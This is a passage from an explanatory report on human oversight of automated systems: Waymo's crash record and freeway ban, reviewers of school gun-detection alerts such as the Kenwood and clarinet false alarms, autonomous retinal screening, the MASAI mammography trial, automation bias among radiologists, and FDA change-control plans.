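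### How often Waymo's cars injure people

The fleet that had these failures still appears to injure far fewer people than human drivers do. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers.

The most detailed published comparison of Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers is by Waymo's own researchers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025) counted crashes, regardless of fault, involving Waymo cars with nobody behind the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared the rate per mile with that of police-reported crashes by human drivers in the same areas, adjusting the human figures for injuries not reported to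 the police and for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Per mile, Waymo had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury-causing crashes between vehicles at junctions.

This study is much better evidence than Tesla's comparison of Autopilot with other driving, because it compares driving in the same places and on the same type of road. Waymo also has to report its crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check its crash count. The figure for human drivers is less certain because it depends on an estimate of unreported injuries. It also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so the study doesn't establish that Waymo outperforms a sober, attentive driver in a new car.

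Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers. Waymo claimed to have driven more than 170 million miles by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. At the US rate of roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about two deaths over that distance. With an expected count that small, the actual count could easily be zero or four by chance.

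Raw crash totals are even less informative, because they depend partly on fleet size. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were in 536 of the 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles that California recorded in 2026 up to 19 November. But Waymo runs by far the largest driverless fleet in the state. In Los Angeles, its crashes tripled in 2025 as it added cars, while its crash rate per million miles fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

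Waymo's good safety record is weak evidence of how its cars handle closed freeway lanes. Kusano and colleagues compared driving on surface streets, and Waymo did not offer freeway rides until after their study. The eleven entries into closed lanes since October would not count in a comparison of crashes either, because nobody was hit. A car that drives past road workers at speed without hitting them still adds crash-free miles to the total. To compare this risk with that of human drivers, regulators would need to know how often people drive into closed lanes by mistake.

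### Narrowing the domain or repairing the software

The main advantage of a restriction is speed. Waymo applied its flood restrictions to the whole fleet on the day of the San Antonio incident, whereas the correction for hand signals took months. Engineers can also impose a restriction before they understand what caused the failure.

The objection is that a company restricts only what has already gone wrong. Waymo issued its first recall in February 2024, after two of its cars hit the same towed pickup truck within minutes of each other (Cuthbertson, 2024, *Two driverless cars crash into the same truck, prompting first Waymo recall*). Later recalls concerned utility poles, chains and gates, then school buses, floods and construction zones (Roads & Bridges, *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*). Few of these corrections would have prevented the next failure. The Next Web argues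 that Waymo's expansion exposes such cases faster than its software can handle them, and adds that freeway construction is an everyday condition.

Keeping cars away from closures requires someone or something to know where every closure is, and on 9 November that failed. Keeping them off freeways requires only a map, so it also prevents incidents with traffic breaks and with freeway hazards that nobody has thought of. But it moves some trips to surface streets, where crashes per mile are more frequent, or to cars with human drivers. If Waymo's cars are as much safer than human drivers as the company claims, a long ban could cause some injuries as well as prevent others.

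Brettin and colleagues propose a criterion that doesn't depend on the last incident. They would let a remotely assisted car drive only where it can still carry out an adequate minimal risk manoeuvre if the connection fails. On freeways, a company would have to ask whether a car among road workers can stop without endangering them or the traffic behind it. The company can assess this for each type of road before it opens the service. Applying the criterion will not detect a misread hand signal, but it limits the damage when the software fails to recognise something.

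Waymo's cars also share software, so they tend to repeat one another's mistakes on the same day, as they did with the five entries in Phoenix and the seven in the Bay Area. The company could close a stretch of road to the whole fleet as soon as one car enters it wrongly. This would not help the first car, and somebody would still have to notice its error. Passengers, road crews and police officers often notice first, so they need a quick way to reach a person at the company who can close the road to the fleet.

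## School gun detection: a person checks each alert

In schools that use AI to look for guns, a reviewer checks each alert and decides whether to call the police, which makes this a human-in-the-loop design. By contrast, nobody was checking how Waymo's software had interpreted the scene when its cars drove into closed lanes. Even with reviewers, police rushed to two schools in late 2025 where nobody had a gun. In Maryland, reviewers had correctly cancelled the alert 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. In Florida, reviewers mistook a clarinet for a rifle.

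### From a camera image to a police call

The software runs on a school's existing security cameras. A classifier, trained on images such as people holding guns, searches the video for objects that look like firearms. If an object scores above a set threshold, the system sends the image to a reviewer, sometimes with a short clip. The reviewer confirms or cancels the alert. Omnilert, a Virginia company that sells one of these systems, claims in a press release that its own staff can verify an alert in as little as three seconds.

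The documented scenario is a firearm that a camera can see, which excludes a gun in a backpack. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) states that no weapon detection system is fully accurate, so a person must verify every alert. Four of the state's 24 school systems were using AI on camera video, and six were considering it. The school systems' own security staff usually check the alerts, and several people receive each one in case someone misses it. Some vendors offer to check alerts for an extra fee.

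Baltimore County's school system introduced Omnilert in 2023. Its safety department reviews the alerts and notifies the police if it confirms one. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), a Newsweek article produced with an AI assistant, reports that Omnilert's monitoring staff also screen the alerts before the district gets them. ZeroEyes, a competitor, relies on its own analysts, who have military or police experience and contact the school or the police only after confirming an alert.

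A vendor's analysts see alerts from many schools, so they get more practice than a district's staff. They can also cover nights and weekends for districts that can't afford to staff those hours. But district staff are more likely to know that football practice has just ended or that students are wearing costumes that day, and they can phone someone in the building.

### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

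Taki Allen, who was 16, was outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice. He had been eating Doritos while they waited for a ride home. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published this timeline of what followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The school system's head of safety, a safety manager and a facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
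| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, the police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Allen told WMAR, a local television station, that about eight police cars pulled up and officers got out with guns pointed at him. They made him kneel and handcuffed him.

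Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated the incident, and The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported the findings. Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. Only trained safety staff were responsible for confirming or cancelling it. The school system says it notifies other administrators "for awareness purposes" and expects them to contact the central safety office with any concerns.

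The principal had opened a link in a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text announcing a cancellation. The principal tried to contact safety staff but noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds.

The reviewers at Kenwood quickly and correctly cancelled the alert, but this did not stop the police response. The alert was closed in the safety office, but the picture stayed on other people's phones. By the time the alert reached patrol officers, it had become a report of an armed person. The police department said its officers responded "appropriately and proportionally" to the information they had, The Banner reported. But the department already had better information, since its own facilitator had helped cancel the alert. The precinct could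 have learned of the cancellation by checking the alert's status before sending anyone.

The alert system should show everyone who opens a cancelled alert that it is cancelled. This is safer than forbidding principals to call the police, because the reviewers might be wrong on another day. A principal who sees what looks like a gun near students and can't reach the safety office should call.

The number of recipients matters too. Suppose each has a 2% chance of missing a cancellation, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person misses it is:

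With 15 recipients: 1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 26%

With 3 recipients: 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 6%

The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people get alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and train executive staff and police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November. It had told investigators that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but it had no attendance logs to prove it.

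Training works only if people remember it under stress, much as Tesla's manual works only if drivers follow it. A stronger fix would be to have the software replace the image on every phone with a cancellation notice. The district could also send alerts to principals only after a reviewer confirms them. That would have prevented the Kenwood call, but in a real attack the people in the building would learn of the gun later, perhaps by a minute or two, and might not learn of it at all if the reviewers were unavailable. A compromise is to notify the principal automatically if no reviewer has decided within, say, 30 seconds.

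On 17 November 2026, four students sued the district, the police and Omnilert, asking a court to stop the district and the police from using Omnilert until there are adequate verification procedures and training. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) quotes their claim that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts." This overstates the problem, because the district had a protocol that produced the right decision within two minutes. The students have a stronger case on what happened after the cancellation.

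Allen is Black, and his family believes race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software detects objects and doesn't consider a person's race or gender. This doesn't fully answer the family's concern, because a classifier that never receives race as an input could still make more mistakes with dark-skinned hands or in poor light. Comparing false alert rates between groups would show whether it does. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which no test of the software could answer.

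### Lawton Chiles Middle School, 9 December 2025

Seven weeks after Kenwood, ZeroEyes alerted police to a man in camouflage who appeared to be pointing a rifle down a hallway at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The school went into lockdown and an officer searched classrooms. Dispatchers then told the officer that, on a closer look, the weapon might be a band instrument. The officer found a student with a clarinet among those hiding in the band room, according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025). The student was dressed as a military character from a Christmas film for a themed dress-up day.

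This time the reviewers made the mistake, as ZeroEyes' analysts saw the picture and confirmed the alert. It was a hard case. WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* reports from the police file that the student was also wearing a tactical vest and held the clarinet like a shouldered rifle. Costumes and clarinets are both ordinary in a middle school, but together they looked like an attack. Someone at the school would probably have known about the dress-up day. An attacker could come on a dress-up day too, so knowing about it should not have been enough to cancel the alert, but it was a reason to look again. When the dispatchers looked again, they recognised the likely error within minutes.

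ZeroEyes denies that the alert was an error. Its co-founder Sam Alaimo told The Washington Post that sending police was better than not sending them, and that school and police leaders want an alert even if the analyst has only "a fraction of a doubt." The district's superintendent also said the system had worked as intended. The principal wrote to families, asking them to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon.

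The argument for accepting false alarms, such as a lockdown over a clarinet, is that with even a minute's warning, staff can lock doors before anyone fires. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said in a company press release that in most school shootings, including those at Sandy Hook and Uvalde, the attackers were outside and visible on camera first.

Critics reply that false alarms are also dangerous. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network warned that armed officers may arrive expecting a shooter, and that people who hear too many false alarms stop taking alarms seriously. The Kenwood incident supports her first point, because officers pointed guns at an unarmed teenager. Whether early warning is worth the risk depends on how many false alarms there are for each real gun and how often the warning comes in time to help.

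### Ten false alarms for each gun

Even a very accurate reviewer will send police to many false alarms if real guns are rare. Suppose the software produces 1,000 false alerts for each real gun. The reviewer confirms every real gun, but also wrongly confirms 1% of the false alerts:

1,000 × 0.01 = 10 false alarms for each real gun

1 ÷ (10 + 1) ≈ 9% of police calls involve a gun

The reviewer correctly dismisses 99% of the false alerts, which reduces police callouts from 1,001 to 11. Officers should know before they arrive that there is still roughly a 91% chance that nobody has a gun.

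The invented ratio is plausible. Matthews reports that, according to the inspector general, Omnilert's monitoring removed 96% of the objects its software flagged in Baltimore County. Of the alerts sent to the district over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. At those rates, 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects would reach the district and fewer than four, or less than one in 2,500, would need police. Some of the others were replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so not all of them were software errors.

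The students say in their lawsuit that the software gave the Kenwood object a 90% probability of being a firearm. If reviewers see such a number, they could easily assume that nine out of ten similar alerts are real. The true share could be far lower because so few alerts overall involve real guns.

### How the fear of missing a gun changes the decision

A reviewer may be blamed for deaths if she cancels a real alert, but if she confirms a false one, she can say she was being careful. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told The Washington Post that a reviewer with seconds to decide on a computer alert for a gun will err towards confirming it. Automation bias also makes reviewers more likely to confirm alerts.

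The effect is to lower the reviewer's threshold, meaning how sure she must be before she confirms. A lower threshold catches more guns and causes more false alarms, even though she is no better at telling a gun from a clarinet. The table uses invented error rates for 100 real guns and 100,000 false alerts:

| Reviewer | Real guns confirmed | Real guns missed | False alarms sent to police |
|---|---|---|---|
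| Strict: confirms 90% of guns and 1% of false alerts | 90 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Lenient: confirms 99% of guns and 5% of false alerts | 99 | 1 | 5,000 |

The lenient reviewer catches nine more guns but raises 4,000 more false alarms, or about 444 for each extra gun. Her threshold is better only if missing a gun does more than about 444 times as much harm as a false alarm. Many people would accept that many false alarms if a miss meant a school shooting and a false alarm meant ten minutes of lockdown. They might not if many of the guns were never going to be fired, or if police sometimes hurt a student. A district should make this choice openly instead of leaving it to an analyst who is afraid of being blamed.

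Better information can reduce both false alarms and missed guns. The reviewer could check a second camera or call the front office, though each takes time. A second reviewer, like the one EU law requires for some biometric matches, would reduce false alarms. But if both reviewers had to agree before anyone called the police, they would also miss more guns.

Dmitry Sokolowski, founder of VOLT AI, another vendor, says a person at his company investigates each flagged event from different perspectives before it goes to the school or emergency services. He doesn't believe an incident like Kenwood would happen with his product, according to The Banner's *AI-powered weapons detection system coming to county schools*. Under his design, an alert cancelled by the company's reviewer wouldn't reach a principal's phone. But the design still depends on that reviewer judging the alert correctly, and Omnilert's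 staff had forwarded the Kenwood alert.

### Missed guns and missing figures

Reviewers can't correct the software when it misses a gun, because they never receive an alert. In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville, which used Omnilert's gun detection software. The system didn't detect his gun because he was too far from the cameras, The Washington Post reported, citing CNN. A student injured in the attack sued Omnilert and the installer in May 2026, claiming that Omnilert didn't adequately disclose how camera placement, distance, lighting and visibility limit detection. No court has ruled on the claim.

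Little public data exists on these systems. ZeroEyes says it has detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years, but that number means little without counts of false alerts and missed guns. The company has released little data on accuracy or false positives, according to TechSpot. The Baltimore County figures are more useful because they come from a public investigator. They show how much work the reviewers do, but not how many guns the cameras missed or how often reviewers cancelled a real alert.

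The Maryland Center for School Safety found no definitive research showing that weapon detection systems reduce incidents. It plans to gather formal evaluations for a final report due by 1 December 2026. Districts could collect some of the missing data themselves. Whenever staff find a gun through a search or a tip, they could check whether it had been visible on camera and whether the software raised an alert. They could also warn the police, have someone carry a replica past the cameras when the building is empty, and record whether the software detects it and what the reviewer decides.

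## Medical imaging: deciding which scans a doctor must read

Reviewers in gun detection never see the images that the software ignores. Medical screening has a similar problem, because most scans are normal and there are too few specialists to study every scan closely. A programme can let software clear patients without a doctor, or it can have a doctor read every scan and skip the second opinion when the risk looks low. LumineticsCore, a test for eye disease in people with diabetes, takes the first approach. A Swedish trial called MASAI tested the second in breast cancer screening.

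### An eye test that can refuse to answer

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that may lead to blindness. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the eye for this damage. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that "autonomous" means no doctor reviews the photographs at the point of care. The manufacturer, Digital Diagnostics, has since renamed the software LumineticsCore, according to *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, a review of AI models. The company accepts liability by contract, whereas Honda's mower manual leaves liability with the user.

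Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a consultancy's copy of the FDA's decision, documents a narrow scenario. The patient must be an adult with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The clinic must use one camera model, the Topcon NW400, and take two photographs of each eye. The camera operator doesn't need a background in eye care. In the trial that supported the application, the operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training.

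The software gives one of three outputs:

| Output | What the clinic should do |
|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy detected | Refer the patient to an eye specialist |
| More than mild retinopathy not detected | Test again in 12 months |
| Insufficient image quality | Retake the photographs or refer the patient |

The FDA's decision also warns that the software does not detect glaucoma or any other disease. If the images are still too poor to give a result after staff have widened the patient's pupils with eye drops, the cause may be a cataract or sight-threatening retinopathy, and the patient needs an examination.

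The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites, and 819 had results that could be compared with an expert reading. The software flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy (87.4%) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (89.5%). Specialists would catch the 65 false alarms when they examined those patients. In ordinary use, the 25 people it missed would have gone home with advice to return in a year, and no doctor would have looked at their photographs.

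### When a third of patients get no result

The quality check is a form of escalation, and it depends on what the clinic does after the software rejects a patient's photographs. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, a copy of a later FDA clearance, contains figures for 850 of the trial's participants. The software accepted the first set of photographs, taken without eye drops, from 62.7% of them. After operators retook photographs and used drops where necessary, it accepted photographs from 96.4% of participants.

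A German diabetes centre used the software without pupil-dilating drops. *Customizing AI-based screening with real-world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) compared the software's results with eye examinations of 1,716 patients there. Staff couldn't get a complete set of photographs from 133 patients, and the software rejected those of another 438, so a third of the patients got no result. The centre also included children and took a few photographs with a different camera, neither of which the US clearance covers.

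The ophthalmologists found more than mild retinopathy in 313 patients. The published percentages imply that the software flagged 165 of them, missed 18 and gave no result for the other 130. Its success rate depends heavily on how one counts those 130:

Patients with a result: 165 ÷ 183 ≈ 90%

All patients, counting no result as a miss: 165 ÷ 313 ≈ 53%

All patients, if the clinic refers everyone without a result: (165 + 130) ÷ 313 ≈ 94%

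The last figure is the best guide to how the test would work if staff followed the instructions. The clinic would then have to refer 900 of the 1,716 patients, so the software would save less than half of the eye examinations. If staff instead sent home the patients without a result, they would be sending home the group more likely to need a doctor. About 23% of those patients had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 16% of those with a result.

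Poschkamp and colleagues also tested RetCAD, a rival product that gives a score even for photographs it recommends rejecting. With the manufacturer's settings, it would have referred only 369 patients, but it would have missed 80 with more than mild retinopathy. A much lower threshold cut the misses to 15 and raised the referrals to 766. The team chose that threshold using the same patients, so it would probably work somewhat less well on others.

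Refusal rates vary between clinics. In *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice*, IDx-DR refused the photographs of 209 of 1,350 patients, or about 15%. The researchers excluded these patients before calculating accuracy. That is a reasonable way to test how accurately the software grades the photographs it accepts, but a clinic planning its staffing needs to know how many patients will get no result.

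### One radiologist or two

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial compared this practice with using AI to decide which mammograms need two readers. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Every woman's result still required a radiologist's decision.

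The score also affected how the radiologists read. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, say they wanted to introduce a "beneficial bias". A radiologist may look harder at a scan known to be high-risk, and may be less inclined to recall a healthy woman whose scan is known to be low-risk. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots on the image. It hid these marks at first, and radiologists were instructed to turn them on only at the end of their reading.

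The software labeled the roughly 1% of examinations it rated riskiest, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They recalled only 38.9% of them, so they were clearly willing to overrule the software even on these examinations.

The software failed to analyse 342 examinations, and two radiologists read each of these as usual. This is a good fallback because a failure takes more of the radiologists' time, but the woman still gets the standard level of care.

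The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, and the analysis left out 19 of them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported the final results after two years of follow-up. *Interval cancers* are those that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. The counts in the table are from Hernström and colleagues and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, a press statement:

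| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. This is strong evidence because the trial was large and women were assigned to the groups at random.

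The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although the university's headline was "Fewer missed cancer cases". The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so.

Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Most of this gain doesn't seem to come from finding tumours that would never have harmed the woman, though they can contribute to any such rise. Hernström and colleagues found 53 more invasive cancers in the AI group, but no more of the lowest-grade early growths that doctors worry about treating unnecessarily.

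### Where MASAI's results apply

The trial screened women aged 40 to 80 at four sites in southwest Sweden, using one manufacturer's mammography machines and one version of one AI product. It compared a single screening round. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years of experience reading screening mammograms. Sweden recalls fewer women than many countries do. The team did not record race or ethnicity, so it could not compare results between racial or ethnic groups.

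Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said that many Swedish regions had already started to use AI and that getting started was rather easy, since it mostly means connecting the software to existing IT systems. Installation may be that simple, but a hospital should also check how the software scores images from its own machines. The manufacturer had set the software to give a score of 10 to roughly a tenth of examinations, but in the trial 7.2% got one. If another machine's images lowered this to 3%, far fewer women would get a second reader. No alarm would alert the hospital, but it could detect the change by counting the 10s every week.

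The trial also can't separate the effects of the risk score, the marks and the choice of one or two readers. Hernström and colleagues note that the gain in cancer detection was larger in the full trial than among the first 80,000 women, and suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the software and come to trust it more. Greater trust may have helped by making them act on correct flags, but it could do harm when the software is wrong.

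Other trials have divided the work differently. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which one radiologist working with AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists. AI alone found about 2% fewer than two radiologists, a difference small enough to meet the trial's standard for being no worse. The review advises against averaging these results with MASAI's because the trials addressed different questions.

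### How often radiologists follow wrong advice

MASAI measured the combined performance of radiologists and software. To find out what radiologists do when the software is wrong, researchers have to give them wrong answers on purpose. The best-known experiment of this kind is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023). Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system, and rated them on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten cases were practice, and the suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases that followed.

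AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns reflects both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. The experiment used made-up suggestions that were wrong 30% of the time, much more often than a hospital would tolerate from a real product. The results show that experience doesn't make radiologists immune to wrong suggestions, but they are a poor estimate of how often radiologists now make mistakes by following current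 software.

Newer experiments give more mixed results. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the software wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans "unremarkable", down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each group had only three readers, so one unusually careful expert could have made much of the difference.

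In the study *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, radiologists saw the AI's findings while they read the scans. Trainees gave higher overall suspicion scores with AI, but the final categories did not change significantly. The software may therefore influence a reader's opinion without changing what happens to the patient.

People can also be more sceptical of a machine than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers received a first opinion from either AI or a person. When that opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the opinion came from AI. Overall accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader, at 80.8% compared with 85.0% with a person. The AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had chosen, and the second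 readers' scepticism did not make up for this.

Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers count automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainees in breast imaging, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. But a trainee might have made the same mistake alone. A more reliable method is to record the reader's opinion first, then show her the AI's suggestion and count how often she changes a right answer to a wrong one.

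Showing the software's marks only after a doctor has examined the whole image may also be a good safeguard in a clinic, because the marks can't narrow her first look to one area. MASAI delayed the marks in this way, though the radiologists knew the risk score from the start. The trial did not compare early marks with late ones, so its good results can't be credited to the delay. Showing the marks late takes extra time, and a doctor who has already made up her mind may dismiss a correct mark.

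### When the machine should decide alone

A hospital can put the choice between machine and doctor in terms of cost. Researchers call it *deferral* when a machine escalates a case instead of deciding it. It is worthwhile if the expected cost of the machine's error is higher than the cost of a review. Suppose an error costs 100, in money or in some measure of harm, and a flawless review costs 2. The machine should decide alone only if:

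error probability × 100 < 2

error probability < 2%

A scan with a 1% chance of error has an expected loss of 1, so the machine should decide. At 5%, the expected loss is 5, and a doctor should read the scan. Missing a cancer is usually much worse than recalling a healthy woman, so clearing a patient by machine should require more certainty than referring one.

The rule uses the machine's own estimate of its error probability, which may be wrong. Suppose the machine estimates a 1% chance of error on an unfamiliar scan, but the true chance is 20%. The scan passes the test, so no doctor reads it, and the expected loss is 20, ten times the loss from a review.

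A hospital may not notice, because such scans are rare. If the machine's reported 1% is accurate for ordinary scans, and a share *s* of the accepted scans is unfamiliar, the average cost per scan is:

(1 − s) × 1 + s × 20 = 1 + 19s

This stays below 2, the cost of having a doctor review everything, as long as unfamiliar scans make up less than about 5% of those accepted. In that case, the hospital would be right to keep using the machine, but the few patients with unfamiliar scans would still face a risk that doesn't show up in the hospital's average.

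Real reviews aren't flawless either. Suppose the doctor sees the machine's answer first and repeats its mistakes 80% of the time, roughly as often as the inexperienced radiologists went wrong in the 2023 experiment. Assume that she is always right when the machine is right. Then the cost of sending her the unfamiliar scan is:

2 + 0.20 × 0.80 × 100 = 18

That is hardly better than 20. Deferral helps little if the doctor sees the machine's wrong answer with the scan and tends to accept it, so in deferred cases it is a good idea to hide the answer until she has read the scan.

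### Why confidence misleads on unfamiliar scans

A typical classifier turns what it measures in an image into a score, and the score into a probability. Take an invented retinal test that counts dark spots, which can be a sign of retinopathy. Its score *z* is the number of spots minus 3, and it uses a common formula for the probability of disease:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

With three spots, the score is 0 and the probability is 50%. With eight spots, the score is 5 and the probability is 99.3%. If dust on the lens adds eight dark spots to a photograph of a healthy eye, the test also reports 99.3%. It has no category for dust, so it must split the probability between "disease" and "no disease". The probability measures how strongly the image resembles one category rather than the other, not whether it resembles anything the developer used for training.

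The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A sharp photograph may show an eye tumour but no sign of retinopathy. The test could confidently and correctly report "no retinopathy", and the patient would go home with an undiagnosed tumour. This is why the FDA wants users of IDx-DR to know that the test looks for only one disease.

Developers can check a product's reported error probabilities by comparing them with how often it is wrong. The probabilities are *calibrated* if, for example, the product misreads 1% of the scans for which it reports a 1% probability of error. But developers can only check this for the kinds of scan in their test set. Probabilities that are calibrated for one hospital's patients can be badly wrong for scans from a new camera or for patients with a rare condition.

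A separate check could reject unfamiliar scans before the machine produces a result. The quality checks in retinal products do this in a limited way, but recent tests of them are not very reassuring. Poschkamp and colleagues compared an ophthalmologist's ratings of photographs of 260 eyes with RetCAD's quality score, which runs from 0 to 100. The two broadly agreed, but the photographs she considered uninterpretable scored 32 on average, and RetCAD's recommended cutoff rejects only those below 25. Many photographs that a specialist couldn't read would therefore have passed.

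A stricter cut-off would catch more of these but also reject more usable photographs. When Digital Diagnostics replaced its quality check in version 2.3, the share of first attempts accepted rose from 62.7% to 64.9%, and the share of final attempts accepted fell from 96.4% to 95.2%. Accuracy on the accepted photographs hardly changed. The company tested both versions on photographs from the original trial, so the comparison covers the blurred and badly lit images in that trial but does not show how the check handles a clear photograph of something unexpected.

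Other checks measure how much a scan differs from the training images, or compare the answers of several separately trained models. A doctor should read the scan if the models disagree, but they may also all make the same mistake, especially if they were trained on scans from the same hospitals. Testing can also miss failures, because researchers can only test a check on unfamiliar scans that somebody has thought to collect.

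Having doctors read a random sample of accepted scans avoids this limit, but as with the low-ranked CVs, a small sample misses most of the errors. It is more efficient to sample heavily after a known change, such as a new camera, and lightly the rest of the time.

### How a cleared device may change

The FDA authorised IDx-DR through its De Novo route, which is for devices with no equivalent on the market. The decision created a category called "retinal diagnostic software". Under its rules, known as *special controls*, manufacturers must test accuracy under the expected conditions of use, train operators to take good photographs, and warn users about what the product can't detect. Later products can enter the category through substantial equivalence, the route Apple used for its watch. The FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database lists AEYE Health and Eyenuk among the companies that have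 done so.

The special controls also require a protocol that defines how large a technical change must be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Digital Diagnostics needs a new clearance for any change above that level. In September 2021 it applied for clearance to replace the quality check, with no change to the intended use, and the FDA granted it in June 2022. A nine-month wait gives the agency time to find problems but also delays improvements, and a manufacturer may put off a small fix to avoid the paperwork.

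A *predetermined change control plan* shortens the wait. The manufacturer describes what it intends to change, how it will test each change, what results the new version must achieve and what could go wrong. The FDA reviews the plan with the product. If a later version stays within the plan and passes the tests, the manufacturer can release it without another filing. Any other significant change still needs one.

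For example, the maker of a retinal test might plan to add a second camera. The plan could require photographs from 500 new patients and set minimums of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, the thresholds in IDx-DR's original trial. If the retrained software met both, clinics could start using the new camera. If the company also wanted to test children, it would have to go back to the FDA, because the plan covers only adults.

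Such plans are still in the minority. The FDA authorised 86 AI devices between April and June 2026, and 12 of their records mention a change control plan, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026).

A company should add new patients to the tests in its plan, because checking version after version on the same patients may produce software that suits them unusually well. The tests should also measure more than accuracy when the software decides how much human attention a scan gets. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one. Of the cancers that screening had found, the old version gave 87.1% a score of 10, and the new version gave 93.5% that score. Under MASAI's rule, the share of these cancers with only one reader would fall from 12.9% to 6.5%.

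That is an improvement, but the update also changes which healthy women get two readers and how much work the radiologists have. It may also change how the radiologists read scans, since they see the score. A change plan for such software should therefore limit how far an update can shift the share of scans that get a second reader, and the hospital should compare that share before and after installing the update.

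## Prescription renewals in Utah: doctors' review withdrawn in stages

Utah has agreed to a plan under which doctors would eventually check only a small share of an AI system's decisions, whereas a radiologist read every scan in the Swedish breast screening trial. The system, from the New York company Doctronic, renews prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written. The state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026. As of the latest reports, from autumn 2026, a doctor still had to approve every renewal.

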